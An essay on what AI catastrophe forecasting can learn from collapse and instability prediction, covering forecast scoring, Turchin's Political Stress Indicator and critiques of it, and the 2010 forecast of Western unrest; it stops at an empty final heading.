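# Lessons for AI catastrophe forecasting from the record of quantitative collapse prediction

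## What counts as collapse, instability and AI catastrophe, and how forecasts are scored

Quantitative collapse prediction uses mathematical models to estimate when a society will fall into disorder or break down. It draws on archaeology, history, political science and ecology. Since the early 1970s, researchers in the field have built computer simulations of world population and resources, indices of political stress, and statistical models that rank countries by their risk of civil war. More recently, other researchers have estimated the probability that AI systems will cause a civilization-scale disaster. These AI forecasters have almost no track record, so they look to the older field, where the dates of some forecasts have passed and critics have had decades to examine the data. Comparing the two fields requires agreement on what their forecasts predict, which is difficult to reach.

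The archaeologist Joseph Tainter (1988) writes in *The Collapse of Complex Societies* that a society has collapsed when it shows a "rapid, significant loss of an established level of sociopolitical complexity". Tainter counts a level as established if the society had held it, or been building towards it, for more than roughly one or two generations. The Carolingian Empire doesn't meet this criterion, so Tainter calls its end a failed attempt at empire building. A loss is rapid if it takes no more than a few decades, and Tainter classes slower or smaller losses as weakness and decline. The signs of collapse include less specialization of work, weaker central control, less trade, less information passing between centre and periphery, and a smaller territory under one government. Roman (2023), in *Theories and Models*, uses the same list as indicators whose decline signals collapse. This helps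 modellers, who can measure territory or trade but can't measure complexity directly.

In a working definition close to Tainter's, collapse is a rapid, lasting loss of a society's political and economic complexity, often with a fall in population. "Lasting" excludes states that fall apart and reassemble within a few years.

*What is societal collapse and why does it matter?*, a page from the University of British Columbia, points out that the end of the colonial empires in the mid-20th century would count as collapse on the usual definition, though most people would celebrate it. The page instead defines collapse as the loss of a society's collective capacity to meet basic needs. This seems right ethically, but the two definitions produce different lists of cases, so a forecasting model built on one list can look much better or worse when tested against the other.

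Instability is a wider category than collapse, but easier to define. It covers unrest, civil war, regime breakdown and mass political violence, whether or not they end in collapse. *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (Goldstone, Bates and colleagues, 2010) counts a conflict involving state forces as a civil war if it killed at least 1,000 people in total and at least 100 a year. It also includes genocides, political mass killings and "adverse regime changes", such as a fall of six or more points within three years on a 21-point scale from autocracy to democracy. A bloodless coup against a democracy can therefore count, as does the breakdown of central authority in Somalia in the early 1990s. The onset is the first year of an episode, and events in the same country less than five years apart are merged.

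### Instability without collapse

Rome in the third century shows that a state can be very unstable without collapsing. By Tainter's account, usurpers regularly murdered emperors between 235 and 284, and civil war was common. Barbarian raids were frequent and ruinous from 248 to 268, and plague returned in 250 and lasted twenty years. The government debased its coinage until the main silver coin held less than five percent silver. Rome gave up Dacia and the land between the Rhine and the Danube.

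The state then grew. The army expanded from just over 300,000 before 235 to between 500,000 and 600,000 under Diocletian and Constantine. Diocletian also divided the provinces into smaller ones, built state arms factories and may have doubled the bureaucracy. By Tainter's own measure, complexity rose. The western empire did collapse in the fifth century, and Tainter thinks the cost of the enlarged state contributed. But a forecaster in 240 would have been right to predict decades of violent disorder and about two centuries early in predicting collapse.

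Rome may not be unusual. In *All Crises are Unhappy in Their Own Way*, Hoyer, Holder and colleagues (2025) assembled a database of 168 historical crises and found that the consequences varied widely, did not correlate with one another and were largely unpredictable. A policy brief by Hoyer, Francois and colleagues (2026) reports that the vast majority of more than 150 past crises ended in massive loss of life, the failure of critical institutions, civil war or complete collapse, and that only a few societies avoided serious harm. The two findings are compatible because the brief counts civil war and complete collapse together as bad outcomes. Predicting that a crisis will end badly is a separate forecast from predicting how badly or in which way.

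AI catastrophe means mass death, permanent loss of human control or civilizational breakdown caused mainly by AI systems. The threshold matters here too. A forecaster might ask about the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, or about a world population below 5,000, and neither question covers a future in which everyone survives but people no longer control what happens to them. How much forecasters appear to disagree can also depend heavily on the wording. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project that brought together AI-risk sceptics and people worried about AI. The two groups' forecasts of existential catastrophe differed by roughly 20 percentage points, and neither group changed its forecast much. When asked about a broader set of harms over the next thousand years (a major fall in population, very low self-reported well-being, or extinction),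 the sceptics also gave a substantial probability, with a median of 30% compared with the worried group's 40%.

### Four kinds of claim about the future

A dated forecast names an event and a deadline: a civil war will begin in a certain country by the end of 2030. If the deadline passes quietly, the forecast was wrong. This is the easiest kind of claim to refute, provided the forecaster fixed the threshold beforehand. (How many deaths make a war?)

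Now suppose the forecaster gives the same war a 10% chance. Neither outcome would refute that forecast, because a single outcome can refute only a stated probability of 0% or 100%. JWGFVR's *Forecast verification*, a guide by a working group of weather-forecasting specialists, says that a single probabilistic forecast is difficult to verify and that verification needs a set of them. For example, if the forecaster gave a 10% chance to each of a hundred separate events and forty happened, that would count against the forecaster.

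A conditional scenario describes what follows if certain conditions hold, such as "If resource use keeps growing at its present rate, industrial output will peak before 2040." This claim would be wrong if resource use kept growing at that rate and output did not peak before 2040. If governments change course and the condition no longer holds, the claim can't be tested. A critic can still compare the scenario's early values for population or output with the real ones up to that point.

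The hardest claim to refute is that pressure is building and unrest has become more likely, because neither a quiet year nor a single riot can settle it. Evidence against it has to come from many cases. If unrest follows high pressure readings no more often than low ones, the indicator does not measure risk.

Forecasters can shift from one of these claims to another, usually to one that is harder to prove wrong. For example, someone who predicted "collapse by 2030" might in 2031 describe that prediction as a warning about pressure. To be scored fairly, a forecast should be judged as its author first stated it.

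### Fitting, testing and scoring

Fitting means adjusting a model until it matches existing data. A good fit alone is weak evidence that the model can forecast. A curve with five adjustable coefficients can pass exactly through any five yearly counts of riots and still be far off for the sixth year.

An out-of-sample prediction is a prediction of data that were not used to build or choose the model. Of the 141 onsets that Goldstone and colleagues identified between 1955 and 2003, 124 came before 1995, so a modeller could build a model on those and then try to predict the last 17. If the modeller tries fifty models on the last 17 onsets and publishes the best one, its predictions of them are no longer out-of-sample, because those onsets were used to choose it.

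A retrodiction is a prediction about past events that the author did not use to build the theory. For example, a theory built on European revolutions would pass a retrodictive test if it identified seven of ten Chinese dynastic crises. Retrodiction is a weaker test than forecasting because a historian usually knows how the dynasties ended before deciding what to measure.

The base rate is how often the event occurs among all comparable cases, which are called the reference class. In Goldstone and colleagues' data, it is 141 onsets in about 7,500 country-years (one country observed for one year), or 1.9%. The base rate depends on the choice of reference class. Sub-Saharan Africa had 49 of the onsets, while North Africa, the Middle East and Central Asia together had 32 in roughly the same number of eligible country-years, so the sub-Saharan rate was about 50% higher.

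A naive baseline is a simple rule that a model must beat to show any skill. The usual ones are "no change" and the long-run average. If a country had 12 riots last year and has 13 this year, the no-change rule is off by one. A model that predicted 16 is off by three, so it has shown no skill.

Forecasts are well calibrated when events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply. For example, about 20 of every 100 events that a forecaster puts at 20% should occur. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) published an early check of calibration on 85 forecasts of rain. When the forecasters put the chance of rain at 80% or more, it rained half the time. They could tell wet days from dry ones to some extent, but they were far too confident.

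The score that now carries Brier's name is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome:

BS = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the stated probability of event i, oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and N is the number of forecasts. The score runs from 0, which is perfect, to 1, which is worst. An 80% forecast of rain scores 0.04 if it rains and 0.64 if it stays dry. Brier's original version also counted the "no rain" side of each forecast, so it ran from 0 to 2. His worked example had ten forecasts, with rain on three of the ten occasions, and a score of 0.19. A forecaster who couldn't tell the occasions apart would have done best by saying 30% every time, for a score of 0.42. On the modern scale both numbers halve, to 0.095 and 0.21. The Brier skill score is 1 minus the forecaster's score divided by this baseline score, here about 0.55. A skill score of 0 means the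 forecaster did no better than the baseline.

AUROC measures only how well a model ranks cases. It is the chance that the model gives a random case with the event a higher score than a random case without it, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Suppose a model gives risk scores of 0.9 and 0.4 to two countries that went on to have civil wars, and 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 to three that stayed calm. The model correctly ranks five of the six possible pairs of a war country and a calm country, so its AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Dividing every score by ten would not change the AUROC, but it would make well-calibrated probabilities ten times too low. A good AUROC is therefore no evidence that a model's probabilities are well calibrated.

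### How to be 98% accurate and useless

In March 1884 John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps began issuing twice-daily tornado forecasts for eighteen regions of the United States. As the National Weather Service's *The Start of Tornado Forecasts* recounts, Finley claimed accuracy of between 95.6% and 98.6%. A critic noticed that anyone could get 98.2% by forecasting "no tornado" every time. The full counts appear in CAWCR's *Finley Tornados*, a teaching page from an Australian weather research centre:

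| | Finley | Always "no tornado" |
|---|---|---|
| Correct forecasts, out of 2,803 | 2,708 (96.6%) | 2,752 (98.2%) |
| Tornadoes forecast, out of 51 | 28 | 0 |
| False alarms | 72 | 0 |

Finley lost on accuracy and was plainly the better forecaster, having caught more than half the tornadoes. The lazy rule caught none.

Political instability is about as rare as Finley's tornadoes. A model that predicts "stable" for every country in every year from 1955 to 2003 is right about 98% of the time but misses all 141 onsets. Always predicting "no collapse" would be right at least as often, since full collapse is rarer still. The always-stable model's AUROC is 0.5, because it gives every country the same rank. Its Brier score is 0.019, which looks much better than the rain forecasters' 0.095, but JWGFVR warns that the rarer the event, the easier it is to get a good Brier score with no skill. A constant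 forecast of 1.9%, the baseline, does slightly better than a constant zero, so the model's skill score is slightly below zero.

Because onsets are rare, a useful model can also score poorly on overall accuracy. Goldstone and colleagues report over 80% accuracy, with equal error rates for the countries that became unstable and for those that did not. A model that classified exactly 80% of each group correctly across all 7,500 country-years would catch about 113 of the 141 onsets and raise nearly 1,500 false alarms, roughly thirteen for every onset caught. Its overall accuracy would be 80%, far below the 98% of a model that never predicts an onset, but it would be much more useful to a government deciding where to look.

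### The families of model, and how far the comparison holds

Models of collapse and instability fall into four families. Stress indices combine measures of social strain into one number. The best known is the Political Stress Indicator (PSI), the product of mass mobilization, elite competition and state fiscal distress. It comes from structural-demographic theory, which traces unrest to falling living standards, a weakening state and competition among elites, made worse by elite overproduction (more people seeking elite positions than there are positions to fill). Statistical onset models use data from many countries to estimate which conditions tend to precede the onset of instability. Simulations link population, resources and output in equations and run them forward. Warning signals are statistical signs, such as slower recovery from small shocks, that a system may be near a sudden change.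 AI risk forecasts fall into four other families. Chains of probabilities split a catastrophe into steps and multiply their probabilities. Trend extrapolations extend a measured curve, such as computing power or test scores. Scenarios lay out a sequence of events under stated assumptions. Expert surveys collect estimates from researchers or practised forecasters.

Collapse prediction is an apt comparison for AI catastrophe forecasting because both fields study rare events and have few cases to learn from. Even the 168 crises in the database of Hoyer and colleagues are a small sample once a modeller divides them by region, century and type of state. Historians also argue over whether a given society collapsed at all, much as AI researchers argue over what would count as losing control. Modellers in both fields have many choices to make and few outcomes to test them against.

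The comparison between societal collapse and AI catastrophe is weak in one large respect, because no AI catastrophe has occurred. Researchers can check whether a collapse model identifies the fall of Rome, but they have no AI catastrophes to fit a model to or test it on. The absence of events so far is also weak evidence that the risk is low. If the yearly risk is constant, ten years without a catastrophe rule out only a risk above about 26% a year at 95% confidence, and a constant risk is doubtful for a technology that changes this fast. The cause is also new. Roman emperors, Chinese officials and modern dictators all dealt with taxes, armies and ambitious rivals, so there is some reason to hope that a pattern found in one place will hold in another. No past society has had to manage machines that may come to outthink it, and the mechanisms in the collapse models, such as debased coinage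 and surplus elites, have no obvious counterpart in how an AI system behaves.

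## Political stress: how the structural-demographic model measures pressure for unrest

The Political Stress Indicator grew out of the puzzle of why so many conflicts break out together in revolutions. Within a few years, elites fight the state and one another, peasants fight landlords, and workers fight employers. Revolutions also cluster in time. One wave crossed Europe, the Ottoman Empire and China in the mid-17th century, and another lasted from the late 18th century into the early 19th. These conflicts would seldom coincide if they rose and fell independently.

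Jack Goldstone, who later helped develop the global instability model described above, took up this puzzle as a graduate student in the 1970s. In *Demographic Structural Theory*, Goldstone (2017) recalls finding that population had grown substantially for half a century before every major revolution or rebellion between 1500 and 1900. It hardly grew from about 1450 to 1550 and from 1660 to 1760, when Europe, the Ottoman Empire and China had no major revolutions. Growth before revolutions would be weak evidence if population had grown just as fast in these quiet periods. Goldstone's dissertation committee still rejected the idea. The sociologist Theda Skocpol, a committee member, objected that people are not passive animals who rebel in response to population pressure.

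Goldstone proposed a theory in which population affects political stability through institutions. He first used it to calculate a numerical stress index in 1986, for the English Revolution of the 1640s. His 1991 book *Revolution and Rebellion in the Early Modern World* applied the model to the French Revolution, the Ottoman crises, the fall of the Ming dynasty and the European revolutions of 1848, as Goldstone (2023) recounts in *A review essay on End Times*.

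Peter Turchin's *A Structural-Demographic Analysis of American History* (2013) describes the causal loop for farming societies. Population outgrows the productivity of the land, so prices rise, real wages fall and rural families move to the cities. Landowners profit from cheap labour, so more families become rich enough to seek elite positions. The number of positions doesn't keep up, and rival factions form. Meanwhile the state has to pay for a larger army and bureaucracy, and everyone resists its taxes. Disappointed elites can then recruit the discontented poor against a government that is running out of money. The civil wars that follow cut births, raise deaths and spread disease, until population falls and the pressure eases. A full cycle takes two to three centuries.

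The pressure eases slowly because surplus elites do not vanish when population falls. Instability in western Europe went on for about a century after the Black Death of 1347–52. On a purely Malthusian view, in which hunger and crowding cause disorder, the plague should have brought higher wages and then peace. Turchin argues that thinning out the elites took generations of civil war and downward mobility.

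Population growth no longer starves people in industrial countries, so Turchin restates the argument in terms of the labour market. When more people want work than employers need, wages fall behind economic output, employers keep the difference, and more people become rich. The key measure is the relative wage, a worker's wage divided by GDP per person. Goldstone, who had used real wages, credits Turchin with this change and points out that the relative wage works for both farming and industrial societies.

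### Pressures and triggers

Goldstone compared revolutions to earthquakes, in which strain builds up along a fault for decades until a small slip sets off the rupture. Structural-demographic theory deals with the strain. The slip corresponds to a trigger, such as the self-immolation of the Tunisian fruit seller that set off the Arab Spring, and Turchin treats triggers as random. A modeller can hope to say that unrest is becoming more likely, but perhaps never when it will come or how large it will be.

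Measuring pressure without trying to predict triggers is sensible, but claims about pressure alone are hard to refute, since a missing trigger can explain any calm. Turchin (2013), in *Modeling Social Pressures Toward Political Instability*, adds that pent-up pressure causes many triggers. If that's right, triggers should be common when pressure is high, and a long calm under high pressure would count against the theory.

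### The equations

With mass mobilization potential written as MMP, elite mobilization potential as EMP and state fiscal distress as SFD, the index is:

PSI = MMP × EMP × SFD

MMP = (1/w) × (N_urb/N) × A₂₀₋₂₉

EMP = (1/ε) × E/(sN)

SFD = (Y/G) × D

N is the total population and E is the number of elites. The other terms are listed below, with the source Turchin used for the modern United States.

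| Term | Meaning | Source |
|---|---|---|
| w | Relative wage | Measured: pay of production workers, GDP |
| N_urb/N | Share of people living in cities | Measured: historical statistics |
| A₂₀₋₂₉ | Share of people aged 20 to 29 | Measured: census |
| e = E/N | Elites relative to population | Computed from w |
| ε | Average elite income divided by GDP per person | Computed from w and e |
| s | Government employees per head of population | Assumed constant |
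| Y/G | National debt divided by GDP | Measured: US Treasury |
| D | Share of people who distrust the government | Measured: polls since 1958 |

Mass mobilization potential (MMP) rises when wages lag, when people crowd into cities (where they can organize more easily) and when many people are in their twenties, the age group most open to radical ideas. Elite mobilization potential (EMP) rises when the average elite income falls or when more elites compete for each government post. State fiscal distress (SFD) rises with public debt and distrust. Polls on distrust begin in 1958, so the modern index does too. *Modelling Social Pressures* (Ortmans and colleagues, 2017) applied the same framework to the United Kingdom.

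Nobody keeps an annual count of elites, so Turchin computes their numbers from an equation for social mobility:

de/dt = μ₀ × (w₀ − w)/w

The left side is the yearly change in relative elite numbers. Here w₀ is the relative wage at which as many people leave the elite as join it, and μ₀ sets how fast people move in or out. When the relative wage is below w₀, employers are doing well and the elite grows, but the elite shrinks when the wage is above w₀.

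Elite income comes from what is left of output after workers have received their wages. If W is the wage and L the number of workers, that surplus is G − WL. Dividing it by the number of elites, and then by GDP per person, gives

ε = (1 − λw)/e

where λ is the share of the population in work, roughly 0.5. Lower wages raise elite income, and a larger elite dilutes it. The formula leaves the state no share of output. Turchin thinks this reasonable for the 19th-century United States, where the government spent a few percent of GDP, and says that the 20th century needs a more elaborate version. The modern index nevertheless uses the simple one.

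For the decades before the American Civil War, Turchin computed even more of the index with a model. It simulates city growth, wages and the number of elites in Massachusetts, Connecticut, New York and New Jersey, and takes only the age structure and the number of federal employees from records. SFD is held constant because there was no fiscal crisis. PSI reaches its lowest point in 1830, begins to climb after 1840 and rises sharply in the 1850s, ahead of the war. The timing is impressive, but Turchin set some of the parameters using the same population data that the model then reproduces. The equations also have no term for slavery, so the model could at most explain why the North was ready for a violent conflict, not what the conflict was about.

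### One wage series, two factors

Substituting the formula for elite income into EMP, with s constant, gives

EMP ∝ e²/(1 − λw)

Elite numbers are squared in the index, so EMP quadruples if they double while wages stay the same. Stachowiak and Pasek (2024), in *Political Stress Index of Poland*, object that this counts elites twice. The squaring can be defended, because twice as many elites have half as much income each and half as many posts each, and those are separate grievances. But Turchin leaves the youth term out of EMP on the grounds that the same quantity should not enter PSI twice, and that reasoning applies equally to elite numbers.

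The published equations also make elite numbers a running total of past wages. Adding up the yearly changes gives

e(t) = e(t₀) + μ₀ × ∫ (w₀ − w)/w dt

with the integral running from the starting year t₀ to year t. Nothing on the right varies over time except w. Turchin acknowledges that the wage curve sets the shape of the elite curve. MMP contains 1/w, and EMP depends on w and its history, so two of the three factors rest largely on one series. If both climb after 1980, that is mostly one piece of evidence, the lagging wage, appearing in two places.

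Suppose, using the modern US parameters (μ₀ = 0.1, w₀ = 1, λ = 0.5), that the relative wage drops from 1 to 0.8 and stays there, and that elite numbers start at an index value of 1. MMP immediately rises by 25%, but elites have more surplus to share, so EMP falls by 17% and PSI rises by only 4%. The elite index then grows by 0.025 a year, reaching 1.5 after twenty years. Because PSI depends on the square of this index, it is then 2.3 times its original value. Almost all of the increase comes from growth in elite numbers, which the model calculates from the wage rather than from a count of elites.

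Turchin compared the computed elite numbers with outside data. The equations imply that elite numbers roughly tripled after 1980. Between 1983 and 2007, the share of US households worth over $1 million in constant dollars roughly doubled, from 2.9% to 6.3%, and the share worth over $5 million roughly quadrupled, from 0.29% to 1.26%. The number of candidates for the House of Representatives also rose by 54% between 2000 and 2010. These data support the direction of the trend, but they are weaker support for its size, because ordinary economic growth lifts households over a fixed dollar threshold and the growth rate depends on the threshold chosen.

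Poland offers a harder test, because its statistics office publishes detailed figures on jobs and pay. Stachowiak and Pasek counted managers, doctors, lawyers, professors and parts of some other professions as elites, and found that the equation's results differed greatly from their count. With elites set at 10% of the population in 1990, the equation gave 2% for 2020. When they matched the computed figure to the real one in 1998, it was negative by 2020. When they ran the equation from 1950, it put 93% of Poles in the elite in the 1990s.

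Part of the problem may be a difference in units. Turchin plots the modern US elite as an index set to 1 for the years before the Second World War, while Stachowiak and Pasek treat the elite variable, e, as a share of the population and keep the same value of μ₀. Even with consistent units, the equation would allow the share to fall below zero or rise above 100%. Stachowiak and Pasek suggest multiplying its right side by e(1 − e) to keep the share within those bounds.

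Stachowiak and Pasek computed the political stress index (PSI) for Poland from 1950 and found that it rose steeply in the 1970s and 1980s and peaked as communism fell. They had to leave out distrust because there were no honest polls, and mass mobilization potential barely moved. The rise came from debt, which grew tenfold, and elite mobilization potential, which grew almost two-hundredfold. They suspect that the equation is tracking something real other than what it is meant to measure, perhaps resentment over pay that builds up from year to year. That seems plausible, since workers in a state-run economy could hardly have been joining the elite in such numbers. It would mean that the index can rise at the right time without its stated mechanism being at work.

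### What multiplication does

Suppose MMP rises from 2 to 3, EMP from 4 to 6 and SFD from 0.6 to 0.9. Each factor has grown by 50%, but their product, PSI, has risen from 4.8 to 16.2, about 3.4 times its original value. Anyone who looks only at the graph of PSI will see a much steeper rise than occurred in any of the factors.

Measurement errors multiply in the same way. If nothing changes, but the researcher measures each factor 20% too low at the start and 20% too high at the end, each factor seems to rise by half and PSI again seems to rise to 3.4 times its starting value. That is the worst case. If the three errors were independent, some would cancel, and typical errors of 20% in each factor would put a single PSI reading off by about 35%. But an error in the wage series affects both MMP and EMP, so the errors aren't independent.

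Wage errors also build up over time. If the true relative wage is steady at w₀ = 1, elite numbers should stay flat. If the researcher's series is 10% too low throughout, the equation adds new elites every year, and after thirty years the error alone has raised PSI by 78%. The same happens if the wage series is right but w₀ is about 11% too high.

Stachowiak and Pasek found a related flaw. When wages swing evenly above and below w₀, computed elite numbers still drift upwards, because the equation divides by w and so gives a wage below w₀ more weight than one the same distance above it. Turchin maintains that the pattern holds for any reasonable parameters, and that changing w₀ moves the turning point by a few years while changing μ₀ affects only the height of the curve. That may be good enough for dating a turning point, but judging how dangerous the present is depends on the height, and Turchin's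 two values of μ₀, 0.002 for the 19th century and 0.1 for the 20th, differ by a factor of fifty.

Turchin assumes that the three factors should be multiplied and doesn't derive the product. He explains in a footnote that it gives them equal weight, and that exponents would be better in principle, but neither theory nor data supplies values for them. He adds that the factors tend to move together, so different exponents would not change the qualitative result. The direction would indeed stay the same, but with exponents of one half, the 3.4-fold rise above would be only 1.8-fold.

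Multiplying the factors has practical advantages over adding them. Wages, debt and poll results come in different units, so a sum would need weights to make them comparable. In a product, a 10% rise in any factor raises the result by 10%, whatever the units. Multiplication also fits the idea that the pressures reinforce one another, so that angry workers are more dangerous when ambitious elites are there to lead them and the state can't pay its police.

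A solvent, trusted state doesn't guarantee a low PSI, because researchers compare each factor only with its own past level. If they measured the factors on an absolute scale, one near zero would hold down the whole product, whatever the workers and elites were doing. The United States had no fiscal crisis in the 1850s, and setting SFD to a constant had no effect on the shape of the curve.

### What the index leaves out

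In *The 2010 structural-demographic forecast for the 2010–2020 decade*, Turchin and Korotayev (2020) list foreign influences that PSI omits: a neighbour that stirs up rebellion, a jump in world food prices, and a successful revolution in a similar country. PSI also omits emigration. Poland had a bulge of people in their twenties around 2006, which pushed up MMP, but many of them left after the country joined the European Union in 2004. The share of Polish emigrants who were in their twenties rose from 20% to more than 40%. Stachowiak and Pasek think this may be why no upheaval followed. They also note that PSI declined slightly after 2010 while Poles grew more divided and women marched against abortion restrictions, a conflict over values that would not show up in data on wages and debt.

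The index also has no term for repression. It includes the state's debt and public distrust of the state, but not its armed forces. A model of pressure alone can't separate protests that die out from protests that bring down a president. Goldstone, summarizing Turchin's later book *End Times*, describes examples of both. In Russia in 2011 and Belarus in 2020, the army and senior officials stayed loyal, and mass protests died out within a year. In Ukraine in 2014, the army and senior officials split, and the president fled.

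The PSI equations also omit a feedback from the full theory, in which violence eventually reduces the pressure by killing or impoverishing surplus elites. Turchin warns that models of this kind are unsuitable for long-term dynamics. In the Civil War model, for instance, elite pressure is still rising after 1860. Turchin disregards that part of the curve because the war changed the society the model described.

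No PSI value marks the point at which unrest becomes likely. Researchers drop constants and rescale the index to suit each case, so a reading of 30 in one study can't be compared with a reading of 30 in another. Stachowiak and Pasek treat only changes by whole orders of magnitude as meaningful, and by that standard the 3.4-fold rise in the example above would be too small to interpret. Their own long series puts Polish stress today at about 600 times its 1950 level, a rise they regard as an artefact of the elite equation.

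To turn stress into a probability, someone would have to compute PSI on one scale for many countries, in calm years as well as violent ones, and count how often unrest began after each level. The closest estimate so far, which Goldstone repeats from *End Times*, is that the pattern led to a convulsive breakdown such as revolution or civil war in 75% of past cases. But those cases come from a database of societies that had already entered the crisis phase, and the estimate has no time limit and doesn't correspond to a particular PSI level.

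### The fifty-year cycle

Turchin also describes a shorter cycle, separate from structural-demographic theory. During long periods of disorder, violent decades seem to alternate with calmer ones, with violence peaking about every fifty years. In 14th-century France, the state fell apart under John II, recovered under Charles V and fell apart again under Charles VI. Turchin calls these "fathers and sons" cycles. A generation that has lived through civil war does all it can to prevent another, but when it retires, people who don't remember the war take over.

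The evidence that instability recurs at regular intervals is mixed. An index of instability for Rome peaks about every fifty years, but its data come in 25-year blocks, which cannot reveal a cycle shorter than that. Finer English data show intervals of 40 to 60 years, while Chinese data show no such cycle.

People do not really come in separate generations, since some are born every year. Turchin therefore built a model to check whether the cycle could arise anyway, borrowing its form from the mathematics of epidemics. Adults begin as "naive", with no active politics. They may catch radicalism from radicals, or from exposure to radical violence, and radicals may later tire of the violence and become moderates, who work for peace. After 35 years everyone retires. Two yearly rates control the movement between groups:

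σ = (α − γR) × I

ρ = δ × I(τ years earlier)

I is the share of active adults who are radicals, and R is the share who are moderates. Naive adults become radicals at rate σ, which can't go below zero, and radicals become moderates at rate ρ. The parameter α is the general propensity to radicalize, γ is the calming influence of moderates, δ is the strength of the revulsion against violence, and τ is the time that revulsion takes to set in. Turchin's main run uses α = 0.3, γ = 1, δ = 0.5 and τ = 10. With these values, if radicals and moderates each make up a tenth of active adults, σ is 0.02, so 2% of naive adults become radicals that year, and recruitment stops once moderates reach 30%.

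In the model, radicalism can't spread while moderates are numerous. The moderates retire over the next 25 years, and few people replace them because there is little violence to be disgusted by. Radicalism then takes off among adults who have known only peace, and peaks around year 40. Over the next ten years, delayed revulsion at the violence turns the radicals into moderates. By year 50 the society is calm again, and the cycle restarts.

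The model shows that overlapping generations can produce a fifty-year cycle, but not that they did so in France or Rome, because Turchin chose the parameters to illustrate the mechanism rather than estimating them from data. The cycle's length also depends on those choices. Raising τ from 10 to 15 years lengthens the cycle to 60 years, and a short enough delay makes it die out.

Turchin links the two theories through α, reasoning that radical ideas spread more easily when PSI is high. When α rises and falls over a 250-year cycle, the simulated society has bursts of violence about fifty years apart in the bad centuries and almost none in the good ones. But the 250-year cycle is an input to the simulation, which doesn't generate it from wages, elites and debt.

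Violence in the United States peaked around 1870, 1920 and 1970, so on this roughly 50-year cycle another peak was due around 2020. Turchin and Korotayev left the cycle out of the PSI model behind the 2010 forecast of growing unrest, partly because they expected it to raise unrest too. A rise in American unrest around 2020 would therefore fit both the cycle and the model, and could not by itself show that wages, elites and debt had caused it.

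## Out-of-sample prediction: the 2010 forecast of unrest in the United States and Western Europe

In early 2010 the journal *Nature* ran a collection of predictions by scientists and policymakers about the year 2020. Turchin, then at the University of Connecticut, sent in a prediction about society as a whole, which the journal printed as a short letter on 4 February. Turchin wrote that instability was "likely" to grow over the next decade, both in western Europe and in the United States.

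Turchin supported his forecast with American economic trends since the 1970s and a 50-year cycle of American violence. The Lexington Institute's *Is America Entering A Period Of Political Instability?*, written soon afterwards, quotes his list of trends: flat or falling real wages, a widening gap between rich and poor, too many young people with advanced degrees, and soaring public debt. Davies (2023), in *Peter Turchin’s empty prophecies*, quotes his description of the cycle, with spikes around 1870, 1920 and 1970 and perhaps another around 2020.

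The forecast specified a direction, two regions and a decade, but no measure of instability, no threshold and no probability beyond "likely". Almost any clear rise in unrest by 2020 would therefore have fulfilled it. According to Dahl's (2013) commentary on the letter, the two regions could avoid the crisis only by reducing social inequality. If governments had reduced inequality and the decade had stayed quiet, Turchin could still have kept the theory.

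Turchin and Korotayev judged the forecast on the years 2010 to 2020, but Turchin wrote in both 2017 and 2026 that it was about the 2020s. The letter partly supports both readings, because Turchin expected instability to grow over the decade and peak near its end. But if a rise in either decade counts as a success, the forecast has twenty years in which to come true.

Turchin and Korotayev's 2020 account of the grounds for the forecast is also hard to reconcile with the 2010 letter, in which Turchin counted the years since the last outbreak. They warn against forecasting the next outbreak that way and argue that forecasters should measure structural pressures instead. They credit the 2010 success to the Political Stress Indicator alone. One of their reasons for leaving out the 50-year cycle is that the original forecast didn't use it, and adding it now would contaminate the test.

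### The 2020 assessment

Turchin and Korotayev checked the forecast against the Cross-National Time-Series Data Archive, a database of yearly figures for more than 200 countries, which then ran to 2018. They finished the analysis in January 2020, so the test did not include the events that made the forecast famous, the pandemic and the protests over the police killing of George Floyd.

The test of the forecast used two of the archive's eight categories of domestic conflict, anti-government demonstrations and riots. An anti-government demonstration is a peaceful gathering of at least 100 people against government policy or authority. A riot is a violent demonstration or clash involving more than 100 citizens. The test left out categories such as purges, revolutions and major government crises because these are too rare in rich democracies to show a trend.

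In the United States and the United Kingdom, the yearly numbers of demonstrations and riots each rose about tenfold after 2010. Riots had dominated the previous American wave in the late 1960s, but after 2010 peaceful demonstrations were five times as common as riots. In Britain, riots were about twice as frequent as demonstrations in the early 1980s, but demonstrations far outnumbered riots in the 2010s.

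France, Italy and Spain followed the same pattern after 2010, although their earlier peaks had come at different times. Turchin and Korotayev omitted Germany because reunification in 1990 complicates its series. They concluded that the structural-demographic models had accurately predicted events in the United States and the United Kingdom, and that this strengthened the theory.

The letter's forecast was right about the direction of change in every country examined. Most of the additional events were peaceful, though, and a tenfold rise in rallies is unrest only in a weak sense. It is weak evidence that a society is closer to civil war.

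### What was fixed in advance

The forecast is strictly out-of-sample only if Turchin settled the model, the outcome and the standard of success before the data came in. Most of these became public later.

| Date | What became public |
|---|---|
| February 2010 | Direction, regions and decade of the forecast |
| 2012 | Turchin's database of deadly political violence in the United States |
| 2013 | The PSI equations and the US data behind them |
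| January 2017 | Numerical thresholds, for the 2020s only |
| 2017 | The UK model |
| 2020 | The outcome measures for judging the 2010 forecast |

In *The Science behind My Forecast for 2020*, Turchin (2020) writes that he began collecting data on the United States around 2006, presented the work to colleagues at the Santa Fe Institute in 2008, and had a fully developed model by early 2010, but that the letter was too short to include it. There is no reason to doubt this, but outsiders can't check whether the 2013 equations are the same as the 2010 ones. The PSI curve in the 2020 assessment also uses data up to 2011 before its projection starts, though two extra years probably make little difference to a model of slow trends.

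The claim about Britain is much weaker. In a 2017 paper, Ortmans, Korotayev and colleagues applied the US equations to the United Kingdom and forecast growing instability into the 2020s. British protest had already been rising for several years by then, and only the assessment's 2018 data came after the paper. The UK model therefore can't have predicted the rise in the 2010s, though its forecast for the 2020s may still prove correct.

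Turchin and Korotayev also chose the outcome measures when the decade was nearly over. They explain the choice, and it looks reasonable, but Turchin had already published a database of deadly political violence by 2012, and they used it only to check the archive's figures for earlier decades. Turchin (2020) wrote in a June blog post that they had looked at a variety of indicators and that "almost all of them" had gone up. Looking at several indicators before choosing among them raises the chance of finding one that supports the forecast.

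### What a naive baseline would have said

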